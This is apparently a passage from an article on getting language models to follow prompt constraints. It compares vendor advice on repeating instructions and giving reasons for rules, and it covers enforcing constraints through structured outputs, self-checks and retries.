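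OpenAI also recommends stating each instruction only once. In its own tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. This seems to contradict the translation experiment, in which repeating a rule at the end of the prompt raised compliance from 75% to 84%. But OpenAI's leaner prompts also had fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, so removing repetition may not be what raised the scores. Repeating one constraint is also very different from filling a long prompt with duplicates.

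#### Giving reasons

Anthropic recommends explaining why a rule exists. Its guide replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a sentence saying that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. MulDimIF's embedded prompts also give reasons, but models scored worst on them.

However, Anthropic's reason gives the model new information, from which it could infer that it should avoid other unpronounceable symbols too, whereas a reason such as "to provide a comprehensive overview" adds nothing to a minimum of 150 words. Useful reasons might improve compliance while empty ones reduce it, but neither source tests this.

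#### Taking the constraint out of the prompt

Developers can enforce some constraints outside the prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer structured outputs, which make the answer follow a specified JSON format. Anthropic also suggests asking the model to check its answer against the requirements before finishing, except with Claude Opus 5, which tends to check too much when told to.

Code can check a word limit or a required keyword and prompt the model again if the first answer fails. A model that meets every constraint 60% of the time would succeed within three tries 94% of the time if the tries were independent. In practice the figure would be lower, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard prompts.
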